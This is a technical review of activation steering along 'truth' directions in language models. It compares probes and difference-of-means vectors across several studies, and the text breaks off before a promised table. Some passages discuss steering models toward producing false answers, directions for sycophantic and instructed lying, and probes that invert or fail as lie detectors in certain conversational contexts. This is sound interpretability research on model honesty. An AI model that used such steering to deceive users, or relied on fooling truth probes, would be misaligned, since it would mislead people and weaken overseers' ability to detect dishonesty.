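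This suggests that steering pushes on the answer, although at these depths the model may already have worked out what to say. Jayabahu leaves open whether the vectors act on a truth feature or bias the answer, because every trial got the same vector with the same sign. The steering runs covered only rival trials, and steering ally trials as well would help to decide. A vector for the bit, added before the model turns the bit into a lie, should push ally answers towards 1 and rival answers towards 0, while a vector for the answer should push both towards 1.

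## What differs between judging a statement and writing an answer

In every steering experiment on labels, the prompt already contained the claim. Given "The city of Lima is in Chile", the model only had to output one word, True or False. To answer "Which country is Lima in?", it has to generate the name of the country. A vector that reliably flips the label can fail on this second task for several reasons.

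### Retrieving a fact instead of checking one

Averaging makes a difference-in-means direction general, but it also removes every particular fact from it. The vector is the same for "Lima is in Peru" as for "Riga is in Latvia", so adding it after a question about Lima can't supply the word "Peru", which has to come from the later layers.

Let $M$ be the log-odds of one output over another, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the residual stream at the steered position. To first order, adding a small vector $\theta$ there changes $M$ by $g \cdot \theta$. In a label prompt the two outputs are always "TRUE" and "FALSE", so $g$ can be much the same for every statement, and one vector can shift them all. In open questions the outputs vary, so one gradient is for "Peru" over "Chile" and the next is for "Latvia" over "Estonia". If these gradients have nothing in common, a vector not fitted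 to the questions will help on about half of them and hurt on the rest. It helps in general only if the model has a mechanism that uses the same truth signal to favour the correct candidate for any question.

Even with such a mechanism, the model has to come up with the correct candidate, and language models seem to check facts more easily than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated each fact in plain sentences. Throughout training, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. Checking consistently developed before naming, and at some points the models checked facts well above chance while naming almost none. When training continued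 on unrelated facts, naming collapsed, while checking declined more gradually.

Davidson and colleagues' results suggest a limit on steering, though they did no steering themselves. If a model can recognise a fact but not produce it, a vector that makes the model treat statements as true can do little to help it answer an open question.

They also rewrote the training sentences to give the disease a different cure. Afterwards the models named only the new cure, but when asked to check, they confirmed both. When a model accepts two incompatible claims as true, it is hard to see how a stronger truth signal would separate them.

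Some evidence suggests that checking a statement and recalling a fact use different parts of a model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies components that several judging tasks share and measures factual recall without them. Recall suffered more than in a random control only in the Gemma 3 family, so the overlap between judging and recall probably depends on the model.

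### Where the vector goes in

Marks and Tegmark added their vector at the end of a complete statement. A question such as "Which country is Lima in?" is neither true nor false, so there is nothing to judge at its last token, and we don't know what the later layers do with a truth vector there. Experimenters can still add the vector at that token and at every token of the answer.

Adding the truth direction at every token restores its direct effect on the output, which Marks and Tegmark's placement removes. Ignoring normalization, this effect changes each vocabulary token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. It could make hedging words more common, but it can't favour "Peru" after one question and "Latvia" after another.

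The pushes also add up. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $q$,

$$\log P(y \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and steering changes every term, both through the vector at the current position and through attention to the steered positions before it. A small push per token can become a large one over a long answer. If steering changes the first token, the model also has to continue from a different beginning. In a label prompt, the sum has only one term.

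There is little evidence on how token position affects truth directions. The most relevant paper, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), computed truth directions at the last token of question-answer pairs. A probe reading only that token reached an AUROC of about 0.96. Applying the same direction to every token of the answer and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model. A vector from the end of an answer therefore seems to fit less well at earlier positions, where most of the steering happens while a model writes. Sadeghi and Becker didn't compute directions from those earlier positions, so we can't tell whether such directions would steer better.

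### A direction that moves with the surrounding text

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on about 5,200 true and false statements in two models with 8 billion parameters. They then put the same statements into short conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. The probes worked well when the conversation ended on the statement, but very poorly when small talk followed it. Training on short conversations instead of bare statements didn't fix this. Adding a closing phrase that asked the model to look for lies in the conversation did help, and one that asked it to count letters helped less.

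This failure may be less serious for steering than it looks. The probe reads only the last position, where the information may be missing after some small talk, but experimenters can add a steering vector wherever the statement ends. However, a long written answer resembles these conversations, with claims in the middle and other text after them. If experimenters steer at every token, the vector acts at many positions where a probe along the same direction would detect very little.

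Context changes the direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures by how much. For each statement, the prompts told the model to support or to refute it, with or without a passage of context. The difference between the activations for the correct and the incorrect response gives one truth vector without context, $v_{\text{nc}}$, and one with context, $v_{\text{c}}$. The angle $\varphi$ between them follows from

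$$\cos\varphi = \frac{v_{\text{c}}\cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{nc}}\rVert}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the two vectors are nearly at right angles in the early layers. They start to converge around layer 9 and are closest near layer 15. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, show the same pattern, with the smallest angle between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reaches zero. In later layers it mostly stays level, but in three of the four models it grows again when the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

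If a steering vector is at an angle $\varphi$ to the direction that matters in the current context, only a share $\cos\varphi$ of the push goes along that direction, which is half at 60 degrees and none at 90. Steering across contexts should therefore work best in the middle layers, where the vectors with and without context converge, and the best layers for steering in *How Context Shapes Truth* are mostly there. The measured agreement between the vectors may be somewhat too high, because both vectors for a statement also contrast an instruction to answer "Yes" with one to answer "No", and this contrast is the same with and without context.

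It's also not clear that the rotation matters much for the output. The angle correlates only weakly with the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". Qwen was the only model in which context lowered the rate at which steering switched labels, for example from 57% to 11% on statements with a contradicting context. Each rate comes from the best combination of layer and strength, and the experiment doesn't include a comparison with a random vector. It also doesn't test a vector computed without context and applied to prompts with context, which would be the most useful test here.

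Adding an instruction to the prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare statements with probes on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probe vectors are almost at right angles, though differently worded instructions lead to similar vectors. Marks and Tegmark's vector came from bare statements yet steered well in a prompt that asks for a verdict, where it should do little if the probe result carried over to steering. One possible explanation is that Poulis and colleagues compared trained probes, whose vectors depend on how all features vary together. A new instruction can change how features vary together and so rotate the probe, even if the difference between the average true and false statement stays the same.

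Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on easier statements transfer poorly to harder ones, a result that is more difficult to explain away. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country has an AUROC of only 0.57 when the statements list five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reaches 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations stay below 0.65 on expressions with three. A steering vector derived from one-step facts might therefore not match anything the model represents when it combines intermediate results, as it normally does in multi-step reasoning. This is still a conjecture about steering, because Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what the models write.

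In one case, the direction reverses completely. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B yes/no questions and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. When a prompt included an "opposite day" announcement and a few reversed answers, the probe scored non-factual answers as factual. It may have tracked the answer that suited the context, much like Jayabahu's ally-trained probe. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, and it classified both correctly.

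Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which an AI model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. The second probe kept working on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A conversation about chakras, where the facts are less open to dispute, had the same effect. When the prompt presented a science-fiction story as a story, the scores changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues also report that steering along a single direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

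### Why the best probe is a weak steering vector

Even when the position and the context are both right, researchers still have to choose a vector. Marks and Tegmark's results for logistic regression count against the obvious choice, the vector that separates true from false most accurately, but their scaling rule does not show how much each vector disturbs everything else the model does.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions and held the disturbance constant. With $\theta$ for the difference of means, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within the two classes and $I$ for the identity matrix, the family is

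$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta}{\lVert(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta\rVert}.$$

For very large $\lambda$, the covariance no longer matters and $w_\lambda$ points along $\theta$. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, $w_\lambda$ corrects more for features that vary within each class and approaches the kind of vector a trained probe finds. The unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

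The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this works. The difference of means was $(2, 0)$, and an unrelated feature shifted statements along the diagonal. If that shift has a variance of 1, then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tau = 1, \qquad w_\lambda \propto (1+\lambda,\, -1).$$

Near $\lambda = 0$, this is $(1, -1)$, the perfect classifier, which is 45 degrees from the truth axis. At $\lambda = \tau$ it is $(2, -1)$, about 27 degrees from the axis, and at $\lambda = 10\tau$ it is $(11, -1)$, about 5 degrees from the axis.

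To steer, they replaced each activation $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w_\lambda$, so that the dose $a$ is a fraction of the activation's own length. They measured the side effect as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on neutral text:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p_T(v\mid x)}.$$

Here $N$ is a set of 200 Wikipedia sentences, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. $K$ is 0 if steering doesn't change the predictions on these sentences, and it grows as the steered and unsteered predictions diverge. Sadeghi and Becker tried six steering strengths for each direction and interpolated the effect at the same $K$, so no direction could rank higher just because it was applied more strongly.

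The common value of $K$ was small, between 0.0013 and 0.0020 nats for truthfulness. If a model had only two possible next words, moving their probabilities from 50:50 to 53:47 would give a $K$ of 0.0018. These interventions are therefore weak, and stronger ones might behave differently. $K$ also covers only neutral text, so two vectors with the same $K$ may disrupt answers to questions to different degrees.

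Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B a little before the middle layer. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with lists of true answers and of false answers that reflect common human misconceptions. They computed the directions from about half of the questions, paired with their answers, whereas Marks and Tegmark computed theirs from statements.

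The outcome was a scored answer, which means that the model wrote nothing and the experiment only measured how probable it found fixed candidates. With $L(c)$ for the log-likelihood of answer $c$ and $c^*$ for the true answer, the margin is

$$m(q) = L(c^*) - \max_{c\neq c^*} L(c),$$

and the effect of steering is the change in this margin on the other half of the questions. The table gives the effect of the mean difference in nats and the effects of three other directions as a fraction of it.

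| Model | Mean difference | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Probing works best around $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC is 0.96 or 0.97. The mean difference is a clearly worse probe, but when their side effects are equal, the direction that probes best moves the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference does.

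Most of this follows from geometry. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the answer. The relative effect of $w_\lambda$ should then be its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder it can push for the same $K$. Near the best probe, the cosine is between 0.25 and 0.46 (angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees), and the probe can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$, the predicted relative effect is 0.38 for Llama and 0.33 for both Qwen and Gemma. The prediction is too high for Llama and too low for Gemma, but it matches the general shape of the curves.

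The gap between probing and steering largely persists in other conditions. Across ten depths, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations. The figure of 21% to 64% is less stable. Without the instruction that preceded each question, the effect of the mean difference in Gemma fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference. In Llama and Qwen, this ratio was still low, at 0.29 and 0.19.

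The depth comparison also shows that a high probe AUROC doesn't guarantee a large effect on truthfulness. In Llama, the effect of the mean difference on truthfulness falls from a peak of 0.46 nats in layer 10 to 0.01 in layer 28, while the AUROC of the best probe only falls from 0.946 to 0.937. The effect drops similarly in Gemma. The side effect wasn't exactly equal across layers, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

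The effect of steering sentiment doesn't fade in this way, and in Llama it is still above 1 nat in layer 28. This is probably because the outcome measure compares eight positive words, such as "great", with eight negative ones, such as "awful", as candidates for the next word. A vector in a late layer can promote those words directly, as it can promote "TRUE", but true answers to different questions have no such words in common for a vector to promote.

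Even the mean difference has a modest effect on answers. A change of 0.33 to 0.60 nats multiplies the likelihood of the true answer relative to its strongest rival by about 1.4 to 1.8. A true answer that was 2 nats behind is still well behind after steering. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that a higher margin need not change which answer the model gives. The directions and the test questions both come from TruthfulQA, so some of the effect may be specific to that dataset.

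### Steering toward "I don't know"

In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker let the models write answers, but used a vector for "unknown" instead of one for truth. They took 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as who directed a film, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Each model gave its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones. When all six were wrong, they counted the result as an uncertain error if at most two samples repeated the most likely answer, and as a confident error if at least four did.

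The vector was again a difference of means, this time between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. They added it from the last token of the prompt onward and let the model answer again. The table shows the increase in the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
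| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Originally correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector with equal $K$ | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The vector clearly changes what the models write, and much more than a random vector with the same side effect does. But it mostly changes answers that were already unstable.

Steering rarely produced a correct answer. For 71 questions in Llama, 33 in Qwen and 35 in Gemma, the first answer was wrong but one of the samples was right, so the model could reach the correct answer. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, and the random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There are too few questions to distinguish the two. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, not as retrieval of the fact. This isn't a very demanding test of retrieval, since a push toward "unknown" wouldn't be expected to bring up the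 right name. Pushing the other way would have been more informative.

The contrast between abstaining and correcting still fits the argument about gradients. A single vector can make "I don't know" more likely after every question, just as it can with "TRUE", because the phrase stays the same, whereas a correction such as a director's name changes with each question. The best probe for "unknown" also steers nearly as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, where it gains 28 and 18 points on uncertain errors, and it gains 32 points in Llama.

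It is less certain what the vector represents. The model had abstained from the start on 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so the difference of means mainly separates abstaining from answering correctly. The vector may represent a type of reply more than missing knowledge. A vector computed only from wrong answers would help separate the two, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't test one.

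## Directions learned from statements, tested on open questions

Sadeghi and Becker computed their truth directions from questions paired with answers. Very few researchers have tested whether a direction computed from bare statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, affects how a model answers questions. One experiment measures how steering changes the probabilities of fixed answers. A short search found only one study that steers a model along such directions while it writes and then evaluates the resulting text.

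### Reading answers with a direction from statements

A direction learned from statements also contains information about answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, then applied them to answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Some were correct and incorrect options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and others were the model's own answers to trivia questions, 20 per question. The paper reports that the probes transfer well to both, and proposes showing users only the answers that the probe rates as correct.

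This kind of filtering doesn't change how the model generates answers, so if all 20 are wrong, the probe can reject them but can't produce a better one.

Bao and colleagues also found that the quality of the direction depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but on only four in Llama-3.1-8B. Both steering studies on open questions use Llama-3.1-8B, so some of their vectors may represent something other than truth.

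### Separating general from specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions of many degrees of generality. Some separate true from false in every domain, some only in one, and others in a few. To test this, they built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
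- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

For the first four kinds, they put each claim in the assistant's turn after the request "Please tell me a fact" and averaged the activations over all its tokens. Another dataset covers sycophantic lying, where the model gives up its original answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another.

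To isolate the directions, Ying and colleagues trained a linear probe on all domains together and removed its vector from the activations, using the same kind of ablation as Yu and colleagues. They then trained a new probe on what was left. Each repetition gives another general direction at right angles to the earlier ones. After removing enough general directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. In Llama-3.3-70B, most of the resulting directions classify their own domain well and the other domains at about chance.

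For steering, the paper applies the procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and adds factual datasets from earlier work, including Marks and Tegmark's. It reports results for 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction. It also mentions running with 10 general and 5 domain-specific directions, which probably refers to how many the procedure extracted. Most of the directions come from labelled statements, but the sycophancy direction comes from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions.

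### Which way is minus two?

Ying and colleagues steered by changing the bias of the MLP in layer 15, a constant vector that the MLP adds to its output:

$$b' = b + \alpha d, \qquad \alpha = -2.$$

Here $d$ is the truth direction. The bias is the same at every position, so this adds $-2d$ to the residual stream at every token of the question and answer. Marks and Tegmark steered only at the end of a statement.

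Because the coefficient is negative, the meaning of the result depends on which way $d$ points. Ying and colleagues describe lying as the positive class and honesty as the negative class in their sycophancy data. A probe with these labels points from truth to falsehood, so subtracting its vector pushes toward truth. This reading fits their conclusions, but they never explain the minus sign. If any of the directions pointed the other way, its result would mean the opposite. They could easily have checked this by repeating the experiment with $\alpha = +2$. They also don't give the length of $2d$ relative to the activations, so it isn't clear how strong the push was.

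### A small change in the odds

The test questions are the 1,024 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with checked answers. For each question $q$, Ying and colleagues paired the correct answer $a^+$ with a distractor $a^-$, a wrong answer of the same type taken from another question. A person's name, for example, gets another person's name. The outcome is the change that steering makes to

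$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q).$$

These answers are supplied and scored, not written by the model. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the correct answer over the distractor, in nats, with the corresponding factor by which the odds are multiplied in brackets.

| Questions | Domain-specific directions | Domain-general direction |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 (1.05) | −0.07 (0.93) |
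| Top tenth by initial preference for the correct answer | about +0.10 (1.11) | about −0.11 (0.90) |
| Bottom tenth | close to 0 | close to 0 |

An increase of 0.05 nats is very small. If both candidates were equally probable before steering, the correct one would now have 51.2% of their combined probability. If the distractor was ten times as probable as the correct answer, making them equally probable would take 2.3 nats, or 46 times the average effect. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest and say they change the model's confidence more than its answer.

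Steering also has the largest effect where it is least useful, on pairs where the model already favoured the correct answer. The model initially favoured the distractor in only about a tenth of the pairs, and steering did almost nothing there. In the other nine tenths, the model would not necessarily have answered the question correctly, because a distractor from an unrelated question is easy to rule out. Suppose the question is who discovered a certain asteroid, and the distractor is a painter. The model may assign the right astronomer a much higher probability than the painter and still name an astronomer who discovered a different asteroid.

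Ying and colleagues also measured the two parts of the change separately. The domain-specific directions that worked mainly lowered the distractor's probability and left the correct answer's about the same, so on average the probability taken from the distractor went to other text. On this evidence, a steered model that writes its own answers would be no more likely to write the correct one. Steering might make the correct answer more likely on individual questions, but the experiment doesn't show that.

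### Truth, confidence or a random push

The general direction instead made both candidate answers more probable, but it raised the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with features of sycophancy, which don't help with factual questions. In support of this, the direction for sycophantic lying lowered the correct answer's margin even further. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that a probe can read this sum although the later layers don't use it as a unit.

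The same pattern could come from a change in the model's overall confidence. Suppose a vector made every difference in log probability 1% larger, whatever the answers were. A pair with a margin of 5 nats would gain 0.05, a pair with a margin of 10 nats 0.10, and a pair near zero almost nothing. The results for the domain-specific directions look much like this, including the larger gains for pairs with a stronger initial preference. A vector that made all differences slightly smaller would tend to raise the probability of unlikely answers, as the general direction did. Ying and colleagues don't test this explanation. A test could use only distractors that the model initially prefers. Greater confidence would then lower the margin, while a push toward truth should raise it.

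There is also no random vector for comparison. Any vector at layer 15 will change the margin a little, and without knowing how much a random one changes it, we can't say whether +0.05 and −0.07 are unusual. Most of the 14 specific directions had a positive effect, which would be unlikely if positive and negative effects were equally likely and independent. But several of the directions come from similar factual datasets, so they are not 14 independent tests.

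It is also a little strange that domain-specific directions help here at all. Two of the more effective ones appear to come from datasets of general facts and of chemical elements. There is no obvious reason why a direction that separates true from false only for chemical elements would steer a model toward the right answer about a person or a date. Ying and colleagues point out that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, as many of their training sets do. That overlap explains why factual directions do better than the sycophancy direction, but not how a factual direction could work outside its own topic.

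The effect may have been weaker because all of the directions come from trained probes, which usually steered less well than a difference of means in both Marks and Tegmark's and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference moved the margin on TruthfulQA by 0.33 to 0.60 nats, several times as much as the probe directions did. But they computed it from TruthfulQA answers and used a different steering strength, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the type of vector. Nobody seems to have tried Marks and Tegmark's vector on SimpleQA.

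### Written answers, steered toward falsehood

In *SAE-SSV*, the one study with generated answers, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) steered three base models toward false rather than true content. They computed directions from TruthGen, a dataset of paired factual and counterfactual statements, and added the vector at every generation step. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the text had the intended property.

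Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They select the features that best separate true from false statements and start from the difference between the two class averages. They then optimise this vector so that steered activations move toward the false class while the text stays fluent. For comparison, they tested four existing methods, including contrastive activation addition, which adds the plain difference between class averages, and inference-time intervention, which steers individual attention heads. The table gives the share of outputs that the judge counted as successfully false.

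| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 28.7% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Components of class differences | 16.2% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| First principal component | 14.9% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Inference-time intervention | 31.2% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| SAE-SSV | 34.1% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

These rates are low, considering that a difference of means closed 77% to 97% of the gap in label probabilities when Marks and Tegmark used city statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but even with the best method, 66% to 73% of outputs did not become false, depending on the model. The table also doesn't give the rate of false outputs without steering, so some of the successes may be errors the model would have made anyway.

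Steering with the difference of means also lowered the entropy of the token distribution by 1.05 to 1.10 in all three models, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for SAE-SSV. Such a drop is a sign of repetitive text. In a sample about the first text message, the model steered with the difference of means wrote, "The message said something. It was a message."

When He and colleagues steered film reviews from negative to positive in tone, steering with the difference of means succeeded in 39.6% to 45.6% of cases, clearly more often than when they steered truth. This fits the earlier point about gradients, since reviewers praise different films in many of the same words.

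The sample prompts for the truth task are also less open-ended than they seem. One example from He and colleagues asks the model to confirm that astronomers use the Hubble Space Telescope to look at faraway objects. The model steered with SAE-SSV first calls this untrue, then claims that the telescope is under water. The prompt already contains the claim, as a True/False prompt does, and the answer opens with a verdict. Steering may have flipped only the verdict, and the model then wrote an explanation to match. If most of the test prompts are like this, the success rates partly measure the same thing as the label experiments.

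TruthfulQA is a better test because its questions usually don't contain the claim. Again using Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. applied their SAE-SSV vector from TruthGen to these questions without retraining it and sorted the answers into three groups.

| Answers to TruthfulQA | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| False content | 32.4% | 48.9% |
| Still truthful | 57.8% | 9.8% |
| Incoherent, repetitive or off-topic | 9.8% | 41.3% |

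A vector learned from labelled statements can change free-form answers a lot. The share of truthful answers fell by 48 percentage points, but the share of false answers rose by only 16.5. The other 31.5 points, about two thirds of the loss, went to disordered text that didn't answer the question. Among coherent answers alone, the false share rose from 36% to 83%, which looks more impressive but excludes the answers that steering broke. Those may have been the ones whose truthful answers were hardest to turn false.

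Steering with a random vector at the same strength would be a useful control. If it produced as much disorder but few coherent falsehoods, that would be good evidence that the direction learned from statements affects the content of answers. He et al. compare their vector with a random one in a plot of the activations, but they do not report the random vector's success rate.

The TruthfulQA samples show which answers count as successes. When asked what colour the sun is from space, the unsteered model answers white, while the steered model answers deep blue and gives a muddled explanation about yellow light. When asked how much of the brain people use, the steered model answers that 90 percent of it is never used. The brain answer looks like a switch from the true claim to a common misconception, but the sun answer could just as well be the result of damaged recall.

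Any test that steers toward falsehood has a weakness. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a vector that only makes it harder for the model to retrieve the fact will also produce false answers. Steering toward truth is harder because the model has to produce the right answer.

Truth and falsehood may not be opposite ends of one direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes to pick out true statements and false ones. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the two vectors would lie on one line, and their effective rank, which counts the dimensions they use, would be 1. For their own method, sAwMIL, the effective rank averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2 across 16 models. Reversing the sign of a vector that makes answers false may therefore not make them truer, and He and colleagues don't report trying it.

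It is also unclear whether their vector is mainly about truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest weight belongs to a feature for punctuation marks, and the ten largest include features for dental health and fruits. The second-largest belongs to a more relevant feature, which responds to phrases indicating misinformation or contradictions. These descriptions come from a public database and can be unreliable. Even if they are accurate, the misinformation feature could promote sentences like "This is not true" without changing which statements the model represents as true.

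### An instruction to lie is a different contrast

The best-known example of steering a model's honesty in free text is older and comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023).

The honesty direction in that paper captures how the model's activations differ when it reads statements under an instruction to be honest versus an instruction to be dishonest. The Center for AI Safety, in its overview *Representation Engineering*, claims that researchers can detect traits such as honesty at the point of output and also control them.

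Although this direction also comes from statements, it isn't a truth direction in Marks and Tegmark's sense. Let $s$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $i$ be +1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the dishonest one. A simple model of the average activation is

$$x = m + s\,t + i\,d + s\,i\,c,$$

where $m$ is a constant, $t$ represents the truth of the statement, $d$ represents the instruction, and $c$ represents whether the statement fits the instruction. The difference between true and false statements under the honest instruction is $2t + 2c$. The difference between the two instructions for the same true statement is $2d + 2c$. The truth of the statement is the same in both readings, so $t$ drops out. With equal numbers of true and false statements, $c$ averages out too and only $2d$ remains.

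Adding the honesty vector should therefore act somewhat like adding an instruction to the prompt. Models can follow an instruction to lie in free text, so a vector that imitates an instruction may well change free text too. The vector could make a model correctly report a fact that it would otherwise have misreported, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fix an answer when the model is honestly mistaken.

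Ying and colleagues have evidence that the two contrasts are distinct. In one dataset, they told the language model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Under this instruction a true statement violates the user's expectation, so they labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements in Llama-3.3-70B, clearly below chance. In the simple model, the probe's vector is proportional to $t - c$, while a lie detector for ordinary statements needs $-t - c$. The below-chance score suggests that $t$ outweighs $c$, and therefore that the language model still represents literal truth when told to lie. However, probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance on the dishonest-person dataset, so the simple model is incomplete.

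*Representation Engineering* measures honesty control on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so its result is a scored outcome like Ying and colleagues'. It also includes free-text sample dialogues in which steered models lie or tell the truth on request, but we can't tell from a handful of chosen examples how often this works or how often steering spoils the answer.

In He and colleagues' comparison, a method based on *Representation Engineering* made only 9.2% to 16.2% of outputs false. The method uses components of the differences between two classes, which for this task are factual and counterfactual statements. Their description doesn't mention an instruction to lie. The low rates are therefore evidence against extracting a truth direction from statements in this way, but the comparison didn't test the original honesty direction on judged text.

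## Directions learned from questions and answers, tested on written text

In the best-known reports that steering makes a model's writing more truthful, researchers computed the direction from questions paired with answers. These reports don't show whether a direction learned from True/False statements also works on free text, because a direction learned from answers already contains information about answers. Researchers find such a direction by comparing the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers, so it can reflect anything that tends to distinguish the two groups, including their phrasing. The test questions also often come from the same benchmark as the questions used to compute the direction, usually TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions on which Sadeghi and Becker scored fixed answers.

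### Steering attention heads

Later studies still use inference-time intervention as a baseline. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The researchers use labeled question-answer pairs to find attention heads related to telling the truth and directions for steering them. While the model writes, they shift the output of those heads along these directions.

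An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the block adds up their contributions. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ for the matrix that carries it into the residual stream, the block's output is $\sum_h W_h z_h$. Let $S$ be the set of chosen heads in one layer, $\theta_h$ the direction for head $h$ and $a_h$ its dose. Replacing $z_h$ with $z_h + a_h\theta_h$ changes the block's output by

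$$\sum_{h\in S} a_h W_h \theta_h.$$

Because this sum is the same for every question and every token, steering the heads in a layer is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, much like Ying and colleagues' change to the bias of an MLP. Choosing heads restricts which vectors are possible and can spread the steering over several layers. But a fixed vector directly favours the same words after every question, so any gain in correct facts must come from how later layers use it.

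### Larger gains on newer models

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared inference-time intervention with several other methods, including their own, on newer models. Their method adjusts the dose as the model runs. It starts from a difference of means between two contrasting sets of prompts, with a separate vector for each layer $k$. Call the length of this vector $\mu_k$ and the vector of length 1 along it $v_k$. For an activation $z_k$, the product $v_k\cdot z_k$ measures how strongly the feature is already present. The target is $\lambda\mu_k$, where the researchers choose $\lambda$, and the method adds

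$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The term in brackets is the target minus the current value. If the target is 10 and the current value is 4, it is 6. If the activation is already at 10, the method adds nothing, whereas a fixed dose would still add the same amount.

The matrix $K_k$ comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering that balances the distance from the target against the size of the interventions. Computing it requires predicting how a change in one layer affects the next, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer as linear. Because of $K_k$, the added vector needn't point along the difference of means. They apply the method at the latest token, in all layers, each time the model generates a token.

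To measure truthfulness, Skifstad and colleagues had the models write answers to TruthfulQA questions. Two language models fine-tuned for this benchmark judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Skifstad and colleagues multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones for an overall score, as Li and colleagues had done. They also tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. All figures in the table are percentages.

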